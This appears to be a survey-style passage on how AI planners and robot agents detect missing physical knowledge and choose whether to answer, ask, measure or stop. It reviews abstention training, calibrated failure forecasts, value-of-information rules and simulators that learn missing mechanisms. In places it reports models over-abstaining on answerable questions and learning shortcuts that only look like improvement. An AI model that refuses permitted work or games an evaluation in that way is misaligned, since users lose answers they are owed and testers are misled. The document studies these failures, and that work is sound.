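| Fine-tuned, with the right video | 86.5% |
| Fine-tuned, with random images | 85.9% |
| Fine-tuned on text alone | 86.5% |
| Small text classifier (BERT) | 84.9% |
| Word-count classifier | 85.9% |

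The simple word-count classifier from the earlier check on wording matched a vision-language model with billions of parameters. The classifier ignores word order, gives more weight to words that are rare in other questions, and learns which words tend to appear in questions that call for abstention. When Wu and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models the same question about different scenes, the models gave the same answer even where only one scene called for abstention.

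This result doesn't rule out using fine-tuning to teach a model to check a scene, because the model learned a shortcut that the training data rewarded. Asking the same question in different scenes would help in training, as it does in testing, though a model might still learn a shortcut from the images.

### Training on a single problem

In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) used much less data. They trained small Qwen3 reasoning models on one maths problem, about the cost of a 36-minute call from a payphone. The price drops to $0.20 a minute after 16 minutes, but the problem leaves out the initial price.

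The method uses two copies of a model. The teacher, which never changes, gets an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and otherwise abstain. The student gets only the question. The student writes an attempt, and at each token the method compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the student to reduce the average difference:

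loss = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ s(v) ln[s(v)/u(v)]

Here T is the number of tokens in the attempt, and s(v) and u(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v at position t. For example, if the only two options at a position are to assume an initial price or to point out that it's missing, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the teacher gives 0.1 and 0.9, that position adds about 0.75 to the sum. A position adds nothing when the student and teacher give the same probabilities, so training mostly changes the positions where the student would make something up. Nobody has to supply an answer or label the question as unanswerable.

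Li and Gu made ten updates, each from 32 attempts at the payphone problem, and tested the models on 744 questions in maths, history and science.

| Qwen3-4B | Right abstentions on unanswerable questions | Right answers to answerable questions | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| With the teacher's instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
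| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

When Li and Gu restored the sentence giving the initial price and repeated the training, the model did no better than the original, so it is unlikely that any training of this kind would have had the same effect. The choice of unanswerable problem also matters. Li and Gu tried six others one at a time, and four brought most of the improvement while two brought almost none. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did slightly worse after the one-problem training than with the instruction alone.

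Training mostly changed how the model responded after its reasoning had identified a problem with the question. The original Qwen3-4B's reasoning identified the problem in 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions, but the model still gave an unsupported answer to 42.7% of those 316. After training, its reasoning identified the problem in 356 questions, and the model gave an unsupported answer to 4.5% of them.

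Li and Gu warn that longer training makes models decline hard science questions that do have answers, because the models start to mistake gaps in their own knowledge for gaps in the question. Across the whole test, the trained model gave about 12 fewer right answers than the original and 11 more false abstentions, so most of the new refusals probably replaced right answers. Declining for lack of knowledge could still be an advantage in a robot, since it is a warranted deferral when the model would have been wrong. The trained model got only 18 of the 40 answerable graduate-level science questions right.

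Li and Gu acknowledge that the method has a more serious limit for physical knowledge. The teacher is the same model with an extra instruction, so it can't train the student to be uncertain about something when both copies are confident. If a planner is highly confident that thick glass is safe with boiling water, the teacher will be too. Li and Gu suggest using a stronger teacher or checking facts against an outside source.

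### Training an agent to forecast failure

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trains a 7-billion-parameter agent to state its confidence instead of abstaining. At every step of a task in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, the agent estimates the chance that the whole attempt will succeed. After the attempt, each estimate earns a reward of 1 minus its Brier score, so the agent does best by stating its real chance of success. The reward also includes smaller terms for format and for the spread of the estimates.

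Scoring such an agent over all its steps can be misleading. Suppose two of ten attempts succeed after 10 steps each, and the other eight fail at the 50-step limit. A forecast that falls with every step has an AUROC of 0.90, because every step after the tenth belongs to a failed attempt. Yet this forecast contains no information about the task and is useless as a warning at the start.

Two checks expose this. The first compares the agent's confidence with a baseline that uses only the step number. That baseline had already beaten the untrained agent and, when scored over all steps, did at least as well as every trained version. The second scores confidence only at the first step, where every attempt has the same step number and the baseline falls to 0.5. The untrained agent scored 0.562 there, and the four trained versions scored 0.642 to 0.700. An agent trained in the same way but rewarded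 only for format scored 0.568, so the reward for accurate confidence probably caused the improvement.

The improvement came from recognising which tasks the agent tends to fail. Its confidence at the first step still didn't predict which attempts at the same task would succeed, though in TextWorld, a second text environment, that prediction did improve. Knowing only which tasks are risky is still useful to a robot that has to ask before it starts pouring.

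Calibration improved much more, with expected calibration error falling from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rare success is. Its average stated confidence fell from 47.5% before training to between 8% and 16% afterwards. The agent succeeded on about 20% of its attempts, but failed attempts lasted longer, so only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful ones. An agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would therefore look almost perfectly calibrated.

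An agent trained like this learns its own track record. That should help with types of chore it has often failed, but the agent has no experience with a new glue or coating, and it may not recognise that the new material changes the chore.

### Checks for a false improvement

Suppose a developer trains a planner on the earlier floor-coating questions, in which a data sheet either gives the friction coefficient or lists only colour and price. Before training, the planner deferred on 30% of the questions without the coefficient and 2% of those with it. After training, the rates are 90% and 5%, and d′ has risen from 1.5 to 2.9.

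The tester should first check whether the planner has only learned to recognise the data sheet. One new question could use the sheet without the coefficient but ask what it costs to coat ten square metres, which the planner should answer. Another could give the coefficient but leave out how hard the push is, which the planner should ask about. A planner that has learned only to ask when the coefficient is missing will fail both. The tester should also read what the planner asks, since a vague "I can't be certain" doesn't show that it has identified the missing information.

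To check whether the missing fact caused the improvement, the tester can train a second copy of the planner in the same way, but only on questions that give the friction coefficient. If that copy improves as much, something else in the training is responsible. Training may also have taught the planner some physics, so the tester should relabel which facts it knows before counting false deferrals. Testing on a kind of gap absent from the training, such as an unknown temperature limit, then shows whether the improvement extends beyond friction.

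The new planner should also beat the simple policy of asking every time. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 50 and a question a loss of 2, and the 7B model is right whenever it answers an answerable question, the general prompt cuts the model's average loss on AbstainEQA from 18.2 to 7.4. Asking every time gives an average loss of only 2. If only 5% of the questions call for a deferral, the average losses are about 2.0 without the prompt, 1.8 with it and 2.0 for always asking. A tester who uses the benchmark's 50:50 mix would therefore greatly overestimate how much the prompt reduces losses in a home where most requests are routine.

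## Choosing whether to answer, ask, measure or stop

A planner that has detected a gap in its knowledge doesn't always need to fill it. The missing fact may not change what the planner should do, or finding it out may be more trouble than a mistake would cause. If the fact matters, the planner has to choose between asking a person, looking the fact up, measuring it and leaving the task alone.

### Gaps that would change the decision

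Suppose the sliding block from the earlier friction problem gets the same push of 2 newton-seconds, and the robot knows only that the block weighs either 1 kg or 1.25 kg. The same formula, d = J²/(2μgm²), with g = 9.8 m/s², gives these distances.

| Friction coefficient | Distance at 1 kg | Distance at 1.25 kg | Does it pass 0.40 m? | Does it pass 0.60 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.68 m | 0.44 m | Yes, at either mass | Depends on the mass |
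| 0.4 | 0.51 m | 0.33 m | Depends on the mass | No, at either mass |

If someone asks whether the block will pass a mark at 0.40 m, the robot can answer yes on the smoother floor without weighing the block, but on the rougher floor it has to weigh it first. With the mark at 0.60 m, it has to weigh the block on the smoother floor but not on the rougher one. The robot is equally unsure of the mass in all four cases, so it can't use a score for that uncertainty to decide when to weigh the block.

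In decision theory, the value of information from a measurement is the expected loss from the robot's best choice now, minus the expected loss from its best choice after seeing the result. The measurement is worth making if this value is greater than the loss from making it. Suppose a wrong answer loses 50, the two masses are equally likely, and the robot is on the rougher floor with the mark at 0.40 m. Guessing loses 25 on average and a reliable scale reduces that to 0, so weighing the block is worth 25. If the robot is already 95% sure that the block weighs 1 kg, answering yes loses only 2.5 on average, so weighing is worth at most 2.5.

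An unreliable scale may be worth nothing. Suppose the scale shows the wrong one of the two masses 10% of the time, and the robot that was 95% sure of 1 kg gets a reading of 1.25 kg. The chance that the block is the heavier one is then 0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), or 32%, so yes is still the better answer. Weighing the block once on this scale is pointless because neither reading would change the robot's answer, even though a reading of 1.25 kg would make it less sure.

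*Value of Information* (2026) applies the same rule to questions for a user. The system drafts a few questions, generates plausible replies to each, and estimates how much those replies would improve its decision. It asks the best question only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. The system will undervalue a question if it fails to generate an important reply.

### Do models notice when the evidence is enough?

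Saha and colleagues built their study of how models choose experiments around the reversal in the table. They created 144 sets of physical values, divided equally among sliding blocks, bouncing objects and masses on springs. Each problem gives the model two possible masses and two possible values of another property, such as friction. It also includes a picture of an earlier test, with a ruler in view, that reveals one of the two properties.

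The model can then stop and answer without spending any units, measure either property for 1 unit, or measure both for 2. It can also spend 1 unit on a free-fall test that reveals neither. The right choice is the one that settles the question with the fewest units. The problems come in pairs with identical text and different pictures. For example, the earlier test might show a friction coefficient of 0.3 in one problem and 0.4 in the other. In every pair, the model should stop in one problem and measure the missing property in the other.

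The pictures hardly affected the choices of six open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. When the models had to reply at once, they made the same choice for both problems in 95.1% to 100% of the pairs, and none got both right in more than 0.3% of them. Their average scores don't show this. Qwen2.5-VL 32B made the right choice 49.5% of the time, about the same as the 50% a model would get by always stopping.

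When the models could write two sentences of reasoning before answering, they gave the same answer to both items in 70.8% to 93.8% of the pairs. The best paired score was 5.9%, from Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Picking at random from the five options would score 4%, which is within the margin of error for that score. The program that read the replies also made mistakes. When one reply ended with "ANSWER: STOP", it took a letter from the explanation instead and recorded a mass measurement.

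The models made different mistakes. Qwen2.5-VL 32B stopped on 75.7% of the questions that needed a measurement. The 3B version almost always chose to measure, but when it needed one property and measured one, it chose the property the picture had already revealed 83.5% of the time. The 7B version answered "undetermined" to all 288 unsettled questions, but stopped on 70% of them when it had to choose an action. "Undetermined" was probably its default answer rather than a sign that it recognized the missing evidence, because it also got none of the 288 settled questions right.

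The models' bad choices are hard to explain because the models also failed the study's checks on basic ability. Saha and colleagues had planned to require 75% accuracy from Qwen2.5-VL 7B on questions that stated every property, but no model got more than 50.4%, and guessing yes or no would get 50%. The researchers continued anyway and describe the analysis as exploratory. To work out whether the mass matters, a model has to calculate both distances and check whether they fall on opposite sides of the mark. A model that can't calculate one distance from the formula can't do this, so the models may have chosen badly only because they couldn't do the mechanics.

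One of their comparisons does suggest that poor choices of measurement caused some of the failures. When they kept Qwen2.5-VL 3B's own answers but replaced its choice of measurement with the right one, its success rate rose from 18.8% to 31.7% and the average cost of measuring fell by half. A cleaner study would use only problems where the model calculates every possible distance correctly from stated values. Any remaining mistakes would then be much more likely to come from its choice of measurement.

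### Poor handling and poor judgment

An agent that controls a robot can also fail because it can't carry out the measurement it has chosen. EmbodiedLab, the simulated laboratory of Gao and colleagues, helps distinguish this from not recognizing that more evidence is needed. Agents work with a robot arm and three cameras, and they aren't told what method to use. Thirty of the 35 experiments have a specific goal, usually to find a hidden quantity such as the stiffness of a spring. In the other five, the goal is the best result the equipment allows, such as the strongest bridge. The hidden values change with every run, and on the thirty with a specific goal, the best fixed guess would be close enough only 4% of the time.

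Gao and colleagues record how far each run gets through six milestones. In each of the thirty experiments, the agent has to act on the apparatus, get it into a state where measurement is possible, take a valid reading, collect enough readings, submit an accurate and properly supported result, and put the bench back in order. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 41.4% of the experiments, GPT-6 Astra on 35.7%, GPT-6.1 Sol on 25.7%, and the other four agents on at most 8.6%.

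The three strongest agents usually collected enough readings, and 49% to 56% of their failed runs went wrong after that, often because the agent misread a digit or left a part in the wrong place. The other four agents lost 60% to 90% of their runs before that point, mostly when parts slipped or tipped over. On the thirty experiments, only 8.6% of the failed runs used up their time budget. In the rest, the agent submitted a result or gave up with time left.

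Agents seem to stop especially early when they have to search for the best design. They tested at most one design in 80% of those runs. In 51% of the unsuccessful runs that they ended themselves, they had more than a third of the budget left. But in 66% of the runs the agent never managed to measure a design of its own, because it hadn't seated a block or mounted a lens. An agent that can't build its first design has little reason to plan a second, so these figures overstate how often the agents were satisfied with too little evidence.

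Gao and colleagues then did parts of the agents' work for them. At the basic interface level, the agent gets camera images and sends commands to the joints. The next level adds exact depth measurements and collision-free motion planning, which raised success rates by at most 10 percentage points. A third level adds ready-made skills such as grasping and placing, which raised the four weaker agents' success rates by another 10 to 27 points on the thirty experiments. On five experiments, the researchers went further and carried out every operation the agent requested.

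| What the agent gets | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic interface only | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| A written method | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Every operation carried out for it | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Both | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| The readings as text (27 experiments) | 96% | 96% | 100% |

These agents could mostly work out what to measure and how to use the result, but they couldn't handle the equipment. Each figure in the first four rows seems to come from only about ten runs. The rise from 20% to 90% is too large to be luck, but the apparent harm from adding a written method is much less certain because GPT-6 Astra's drop is a difference of one run.

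However, the instructions for most EmbodiedLab experiments name the unknown quantity, so the agent doesn't have to notice that anything is missing. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent only a physical goal in a simulated kitchen. For example, an agent told to box the one parcel whose weight is different has to work out that it should compare parcels on a balance. The best of six frontier models, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in 23.8% of the episodes.

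When Liu and colleagues supplied the hidden information and tested the necessary skills one at a time, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 80% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 81% and GPT-6.1 Sol 72%. In the full tasks, they attributed only 19% to 23% of these models' failures to poor handling, compared with 38% to 41% to evidence the agent never collected. The agents had usually seen the drawer or cabinet they failed to open, often five or more times. When they boxed the wrong parcel in the parcel task, 71% to 84% of the time they did so before their weighings could have shown whether it was odd.

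In EmbodiedLab, by contrast, handling and movement errors caused 62% to 80% of each agent's failed runs. Laboratory equipment needs finer handling than most of the kitchen objects, and the two teams also count failures differently. Gao and colleagues attribute each failed run entirely to the first error that ruined it, while Liu and colleagues divide each failed episode among all the goals it missed.

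The RoboQuest figures also don't show whether the agent recognised that it needed the evidence. Each agent was limited to 200 decisions per episode. GPT-6.1 Sol reached that limit in 19% of its failures, and about half of those involved hiding places that it never opened but may have planned to open.

A tester can narrow down why an agent failed by repeating the task with two different changes. If the agent still fails after being told the hidden fact, it probably can't do the underlying task. If it still submits too early when the tester carries out its operations for it, the likely problem is its judgment about the evidence. Having the agent list everything relevant that it hasn't checked, just before it submits, would also help. An agent that lists an unopened drawer and submits anyway has a different fault from one that leaves the drawer off the list.

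### Putting the test before the action that depends on it

A robot's software can enforce some of this order. In *I Won't Know Until I Try*, Yuan and Holladay (2026) do this with a conventional planner, which searches for a sequence of actions without a language model. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can perform it, and effects, which become true afterwards.

Suppose the robot has to move every movable object onto a mat, and nobody knows whether a mug is stuck to the table. The planner can record two facts about the mug, CheckedMovable and IsMovable. If both are missing, the robot hasn't tested the mug. If only CheckedMovable is present, the robot has tested it and found it stuck. Picking up the mug requires IsMovable, and only a gentle push can establish that, so any plan to pick up the mug must include a push first. The planner assumes the push will succeed.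 After the real push, the software records the result and revises the rest of the plan. If the mug is stuck, the robot won't push it again, because it can only push objects without CheckedMovable.

A test like this may disturb the scene, for example by leaving the mug a few centimetres from its planned position or in the way of a later movement. The software therefore removes the steps that no longer work and looks for a short sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to the remaining steps. Yuan and Holladay tried this on four kinds of unknown: whether an object moves, a pen has ink, a drawer opens or a container is empty. The robot completed 152 of 160 simulated trials this way, compared with 145 when it replanned from scratch after every unexpected result, and it finished the harder container tasks about 65% sooner.

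The method treats every test result as certain. On the real robot, a mug that doesn't move under a force of 10 newtons counts as immovable, though 12 newtons might have shifted it. The designer also has to decide beforehand which properties matter for each action. Within those limits, the same idea would suit a language model planner. The software could block "heat the bowl" until a check has confirmed that the bowl is microwave-safe, even if the planner is confident or has proposed the check but not waited for the result.

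In *PhysCaP* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model decides what a robot should test. The robot weighs an object by lifting it 15 cm and comparing the torque in its joints with the torque when the gripper is empty. It measures stiffness by squeezing. One part of the system, which runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, decides whether the robot needs a measurement and when it has enough. Another ranks the objects and drops those not worth testing. When the robot has to find the one empty can among four, for example, it ignores the two sealed cans and lifts only the open ones.

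| Average number of measurements | Empty can | Ripe avocado | Base for a grocery bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning of measurements | 4.00 | 4.00 | 9.17 |
| Decides when to stop | 3.75 | 4.13 | 7.80 |
| Also ranks and drops objects | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.50 |

Deciding when to stop by itself saved few measurements, since the robot still picked objects at random. The saving came mainly from testing the most likely objects first. Lin and colleagues ran only ten trials per task and counted measurements only in successful trials, but the difference is large for the cans and avocados.

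The saving depends on the model's assumptions being right, because the robot never measures the objects it rules out. It skips green avocados as unripe, which is correct for the common varieties that darken as they ripen, but it would also skip ripe avocados of varieties that stay green. Measuring a ruled-out object from time to time could catch such mistakes with few extra measurements.

### Sensors, sources and people

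A robot can often get the same fact in several ways. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) studies a simulated robot that drops an object because its grip is too weak, the object is too heavy or the surface is too slippery. The robot can trust its own diagnosis, consult its force sensors or ask a person. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question carries a penalty of 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, replies vaguely 15% and names a wrong cause 5%.

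If p is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected loss from acting on it is 11 − 10p. The expected loss from asking is 6 − 1.5p, which also depends on p because the robot falls back on its own diagnosis after a vague reply. The two are equal when p is about 0.59, so the robot should ask if p is lower than that.

Camera images are poor evidence of why the object slipped. The best image classifier that Pathak and Krishna trained identified the cause 55% of the time, while a simple classifier using the force data was right 98.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL 7B was right 31% of the time from images alone and 51% when it also had the force data as ten lines of text. Reading the force data adds a penalty of 0.5. These figures give the following average penalties for the Qwen model.

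| What the robot does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Acts on the images | 7.9 |
| Reads the force data, then acts | 6.4 |
| Asks a person, if a question costs 3 | 5.5 |
| Asks a person, if a question costs 6 | 8.5 |
| Lets the simple classifier read the force data, then acts | 1.6 |

Asking is the model's best option when questions have little downside, and using its own sensors is better when they have a large one. But the method in the last row does much better than both. The robot already had nearly all the information it needed, but the language model couldn't interpret it. It would make sense to have small dedicated programs interpret the sensor readings and pass their conclusions to the planner.

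The models didn't adjust to the penalty for asking a question. As it rose from 1 to 10, Qwen2.5-VL asked every time and Llama 3.2 asked in 19% to 29% of cases. None of the six models came close to the best policy. All six were small open models, so a frontier planner may do better, and each was tested on about 35 failures of each type.

The benefit of asking also depended on how the person phrased the answer. Qwen2.5-VL picked the right cause 79% of the time when the reply named it in the same words as the robot's list of options, and 54% of the time when the reply only implied it, as in "it kept sliding right out of the fingers". The two models that Pathak and Krishna examined most closely never asked what had gone wrong. They mostly asked the person to confirm or rule out a particular cause, which gives the person little chance to mention one the robot hasn't considered.

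An agent can usually consult a reference source as often as it needs, but each lookup takes time. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives a simple rule for weighing this delay by reducing the reward for a right answer if the agent looked it up. If a lookup leads to the right answer 90% of the time and the delay takes 10% off the reward, the agent should look the fact up unless it is at least 81% likely to be right from memory.

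Agents are bad at giving up on a source that isn't helping. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant paragraphs. The agents called the results of a failing search useless 97% to 100% of the time, yet most kept searching until they ran out of attempts. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to answer only one of 284 questions. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 of them right.

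Telling the agents to stop after five useless results worked only partly. Software that removed every option except answering worked much better, and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate from 50% to 60%. These were trivia questions, which a model can often answer from memory. A robot that can't find the properties of an unlabelled glaze by searching shouldn't guess them, so its software should disable the search tool and let it only measure, ask or stop.

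### A procedure for choosing

The planner or the software around it can work through the choice in this order.

1. List the values the missing fact could have and the best action for each. If one action is good enough for all of them, take it.
2. Exclude any action or test that could cause serious harm that nobody can undo, unless something has already shown that it is safe.
3. Check the evidence the robot already has. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, point out that an agent may only need to put existing evidence into a more useful form, as with the force data.
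4. For each source, measurement and person available, estimate how much the result would reduce the expected loss, and subtract the cost. Use the best one if the difference is positive, and reconsider when the result arrives.
5. If nothing is worth its cost, take the remaining action with the lowest expected loss, which may be to stop.

The software should also limit the number of failed attempts, since agents tend not to do so themselves.

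Suppose a robot is about to pour boiling water into the glass jar from the earlier example. It assigns a 60% probability to the jar being ordinary glass, which will crack, and 40% to it being heat-resistant. A crack carries a loss of 50, and leaving the jar empty carries a loss of 10. If a steel jug on the shelf would do just as well, the robot uses it at the first step and doesn't need the later ones. Otherwise, it has the following options.

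| Option | Cost of finding out | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pour | 0 | 30 |
| Stop | 0 | 10 |
| Look under the jar for a maker's mark, which settles the question half the time | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Ask an owner who knows the type of glass | 2 | 8 |
| Ask an owner who knows half the time and otherwise says so | 2 | 10 |
| Ask an owner who always answers, but calls ordinary glass heat-resistant one time in ten | 2 | 10.4 |

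The robot should look for the mark first, because that takes little effort, and ask the owner only if there isn't one. If the owner knows the glass, this lowers the average loss to 7.5. Asking is no better than stopping if the owner knows only half the time, and it's worse if the owner is confidently wrong about one ordinary jar in ten. The robot therefore needs some idea of what the owner knows. It could ask how they know, since "it says so on the box" is better evidence than "it looks sturdy". It shouldn't test the jar with a little boiling water, because that could crack it too.

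The point at which a robot should refuse an instruction also depends on whether anyone can answer its questions. *CATWAY* (2026) assigns a penalty to each of the robot's possible responses. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a safe one. Asking has a penalty of 1 if the instruction is safe and 2 if it is unsafe. If every instruction is either safe or unsafe, the robot should carry it out when the chance of danger is below about 5%, ask when it is between 5% and 60%, and refuse above that. If nobody can answer, the robot can only carry out the instruction or refuse, and it should refuse once the chance of danger exceeds about 17%. With a larger penalty for fires or injuries, it should refuse at a much lower chance of danger.

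Stopping partway through a task can be dangerous. If a robot is holding a full kettle over the jar when it becomes unsure whether the jar is safe to fill, it should put the kettle down somewhere stable before doing anything else, including asking a question.

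## Noticing that a physical mechanism is missing

A planner's confidence can't reveal a cause that is missing from its list of possibilities, but a failed prediction can.

Suppose a robot has narrowed a floor's friction coefficient down to 0.3 or 0.4. It predicts that the 1 kg block from the earlier friction problem will slide 68 cm or 51 cm, respectively, and it can measure the distance to within about 2 cm. But a coating on the floor has turned tacky, and the block stops after 30 cm. When the robot updates its probabilities, it becomes almost certain that the coefficient is 0.4, because 51 cm is the closer prediction. That prediction was still off by about ten times the measurement error, which is the robot's only sign that its list of possible explanations is incomplete.

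### Surprise as a signal

An agent can detect a gap in its physical knowledge without knowing what it has overlooked. It predicts the outcome of an action, acts, and divides the error in its prediction by the error it expected. A ratio near 1 is normal, while a ratio of 10 or 20 means that the model or the sensor is wrong about something.

*LeWorldModel* (2026) applies this idea to a model that predicts what a camera will see next. In three simulated environments, the model's prediction error was consistently higher when an object suddenly jumped to a random place.

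However, a large error doesn't always mean that something physically odd has happened. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* tested a video model on clips of a ball falling towards either a solid platform, where it should stop, or an opening, which it should fall through. In both settings, the model's average error was higher when the ball stopped, so at the platform the error was smaller when the ball impossibly fell through. A single cut-off, set on separate clips, wrongly flagged about 69% of the physically possible clips. An agent therefore needs a separate expected error for each kind of event, since an error that is normal for a ball that stops abruptly may be unusually large for one that keeps falling.

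### Two glued blocks

*EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that is using glue for the first time. Suppose two blocks stand side by side on a table and the robot lifts one of them by 10 cm. Its physics simulator, which covers solid shapes, gravity and friction, predicts that the other block will stay on the table, but that block rises 10 cm too. If the sensor error is 0.5 cm, the prediction is off by 20 times the expected amount.

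A single surprise like this could be an accident. The gripper may have caught the edge of the second block, or the camera may have confused the two. The robot should put the blocks down and lift again with a different grip. If the second block rises again, the robot has to work out whether its model contains a wrong number or is missing a cause.

An agent can check whether its simulator lacks a mechanism by replaying both lifts with every plausible mass and friction coefficient. However light the second block is, it stays on the table, because nothing in the simulator pulls it up. Friction between the blocks could lift it only if something pressed them together. No parameter value fits, so the simulator needs a new mechanism. A wrong friction coefficient, by contrast, can be corrected by changing its value, because the coefficient affects how far a block slides. Some value will fit the first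 slide, and the same value should also predict the next one.

A plan that works with every parameter value in the simulator can still fail on the real table, because the simulator may leave out a mechanism that affects the result. The instructions to the agent in EMPIRIC warn that "a parameter sweep cannot detect an omitted mechanism".

More lifts may show that the model also needs a memory of how long the blocks have been in contact. Suppose the blocks separate when the robot lifts them after 20 seconds of contact but hold together after 120 seconds, although they look the same both times. A fixed property can't explain both results, but a bond that forms after a certain contact time can. The two lifts put that time between 20 and 120 seconds, and a third after 70 seconds would halve the range.

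### Writing the mechanism as code

EMPIRIC automates this reasoning. A coding agent starts with a base simulator that contains the objects in the scene and ordinary rigid-body physics. It records every action and observation, and works through these steps, often more than once.

1. **Find the misfit.** The agent replays its recordings in the simulator. If even the best parameter values leave errors of more than twice the expected size over a stretch of recording, the software reports that stretch as evidence of a missing mechanism.
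2. **Write a mechanism.** The agent adds Python code that can apply forces, join objects or keep track of hidden quantities. For glue, the code counts how long two blocks have touched and joins them when the count passes a threshold.
3. **Estimate its parameters.** The software finds which values, such as the curing time, best reproduce the recordings, and how uncertain they are.
4. **Plan.** The agent tries each plan in 16 versions of the simulator with different plausible parameters and object positions. If the plan succeeds in 14 of them, its estimated chance of success is 88%. If the result depends on something uncertain, the agent can run an experiment first.
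5. **Check and revise.** The agent states what should be true after each step, for example that two blocks are attached. If this is probably false, the plan stops by default, and the agent can change the plan, the parameters or the code.

For the third step, the probability of parameter values θ given the recordings D is

p(θ | D) ∝ p₀(θ) exp(−E(θ) / 2λ)

Here p₀(θ) is how plausible the values were beforehand, and E(θ) is the total squared error of the replay, with each error divided by its expected size. The factor λ is 1 when the model fits well and increases when it doesn't, which makes the agent less confident in its parameter values. If the best fit leaves errors three times the expected size, λ is 9 and the range of plausible values becomes about three times as wide. But the range covers only the parameters of the program the agent has written, and EMPIRIC assigns no probability to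 the program itself being wrong. The software also leaves the worst-fitting stretches out of the estimate, so the remaining errors can look small even when a mechanism is missing.

Liang and colleagues tested EMPIRIC in five simulated domains.

| Domain | Goal | What the agent must learn |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | Topple a target with a chain of dominoes | Friction |
| Bridge | Glue blocks into a bridge | How and when the glue bonds |
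| Balloons | Release balloons so that a box floats at a set height | How lift changes with height, and when balloons burst |
| Boil | Fill jugs and heat them without spilling | How the jugs fill and heat up |
| Fan | Blow a ball to a target | Airflow and drag |

Each agent had five runs per domain, and a run counted as solved only if the agent completed every task in it. EMPIRIC solved all 25 runs. An agent with no simulator solved 16, one that also received the scene files and physics engine solved 14, and one that had to write its own simulator solved 16. All of them used Claude Opus 5, so the differences come from the method and the tools. An agent that received the correct physics also solved all 25. The Domino domain needs only a better friction value, so it doesn't test whether an agent can add a mechanism.

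The median EMPIRIC run took 107 minutes and 424 simulations, while the agent without a simulator took 64 minutes. EMPIRIC received the shape of every object in advance. A household robot would have to work out the shapes from its cameras, and a badly measured object could cause errors that look like missing physics.

In a test with a real arm, the robot had to blow a domino into a marked patch with a fan, without knowing the force of the wind or the masses of its two dominoes. It tried one gust on each. The green domino stayed upright, and the gray one fell and moved about 12 cm. The agent then modeled the wind as a force that stays constant while the fan is on and fades afterwards. In the next task, the green domino had to reach a patch farther away. The simulator predicted that the wind couldn't move it there, so the robot stood the gray domino upwind of the green one, to fall and knock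 it over. The green domino slid 9.9 cm, close to the predicted 10.1 ± 2.3 cm. This was a single run, and the prediction depended on an assumed maximum mass of 0.40 kg for the green domino, because a domino that doesn't move gives only a lower limit on its mass.

Writing rules as programs also helps outside physics. *Schema* (2026) used this approach on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, and scored 99.2% for efficient use of actions. The same language model scored 58.7% with its ordinary coding tools.

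### Noticing without being told to look

The agent in EMPIRIC was told that the base simulator had hidden mechanisms switched off, and in the Bridge domain the data for each block included a field called "glue_top". The results are therefore good evidence that an agent can learn a missing mechanism, but weak evidence that it would notice, unprompted, that one was missing.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this second ability in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They let 12 language models explore simulated rooms with balls and boxes, without giving them a research task. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one physical law was altered. In one of these, for example, two balls rise when they are close together. The models could push and throw objects and build measuring devices.

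GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law and supported it with evidence in 16.7% of its runs. The other 11 models never did. The standard is strict, because a report that two red balls attract each other fails if it leaves out how the force depends on distance. The models may have noticed more than these scores reflect, but they also ignored some clear surprises. In one room, a red ball started moving while GPT-6 Astra was holding a blue one. It postponed its planned test to investigate and found the law, but Gemini 3.7 Flash saw something similar and continued with its plan.

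When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue about each room, its success rate rose to 28.6%. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 didn't help, because the model usually stopped after about 40.

The models also reported new physics where there was none. In the room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36.1% of reports for false or unsupported claims. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, reported that a gray tile had less friction because a ball travelled farther on it after equal pushes. But the ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result.

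Sensor noise can cause false alarms too. A robot that tracks the positions of 20 objects in three dimensions takes 60 readings at every step. If the noise follows a bell curve and the robot treats every error above three standard deviations of that noise as a surprise, it will get a false alarm about every six steps. Waiting for a second surprise on the same object removes most of these false alarms.

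A surprise that does recur can still lead to the wrong explanation. If lifting one block raises the other, the cause could be glue, magnets or a hidden hook, and repeating the lift won't distinguish them. The robot needs a test whose result depends on the cause. It could pull the blocks apart and put them back together, since magnets would hold again immediately, while glue would need time to set. GPT-6 Astra devised a test like this in a room where a red and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back at the next collision. Either the balls were swapping colours or each was flipping between red and blue. The model made two red balls collide, and they stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

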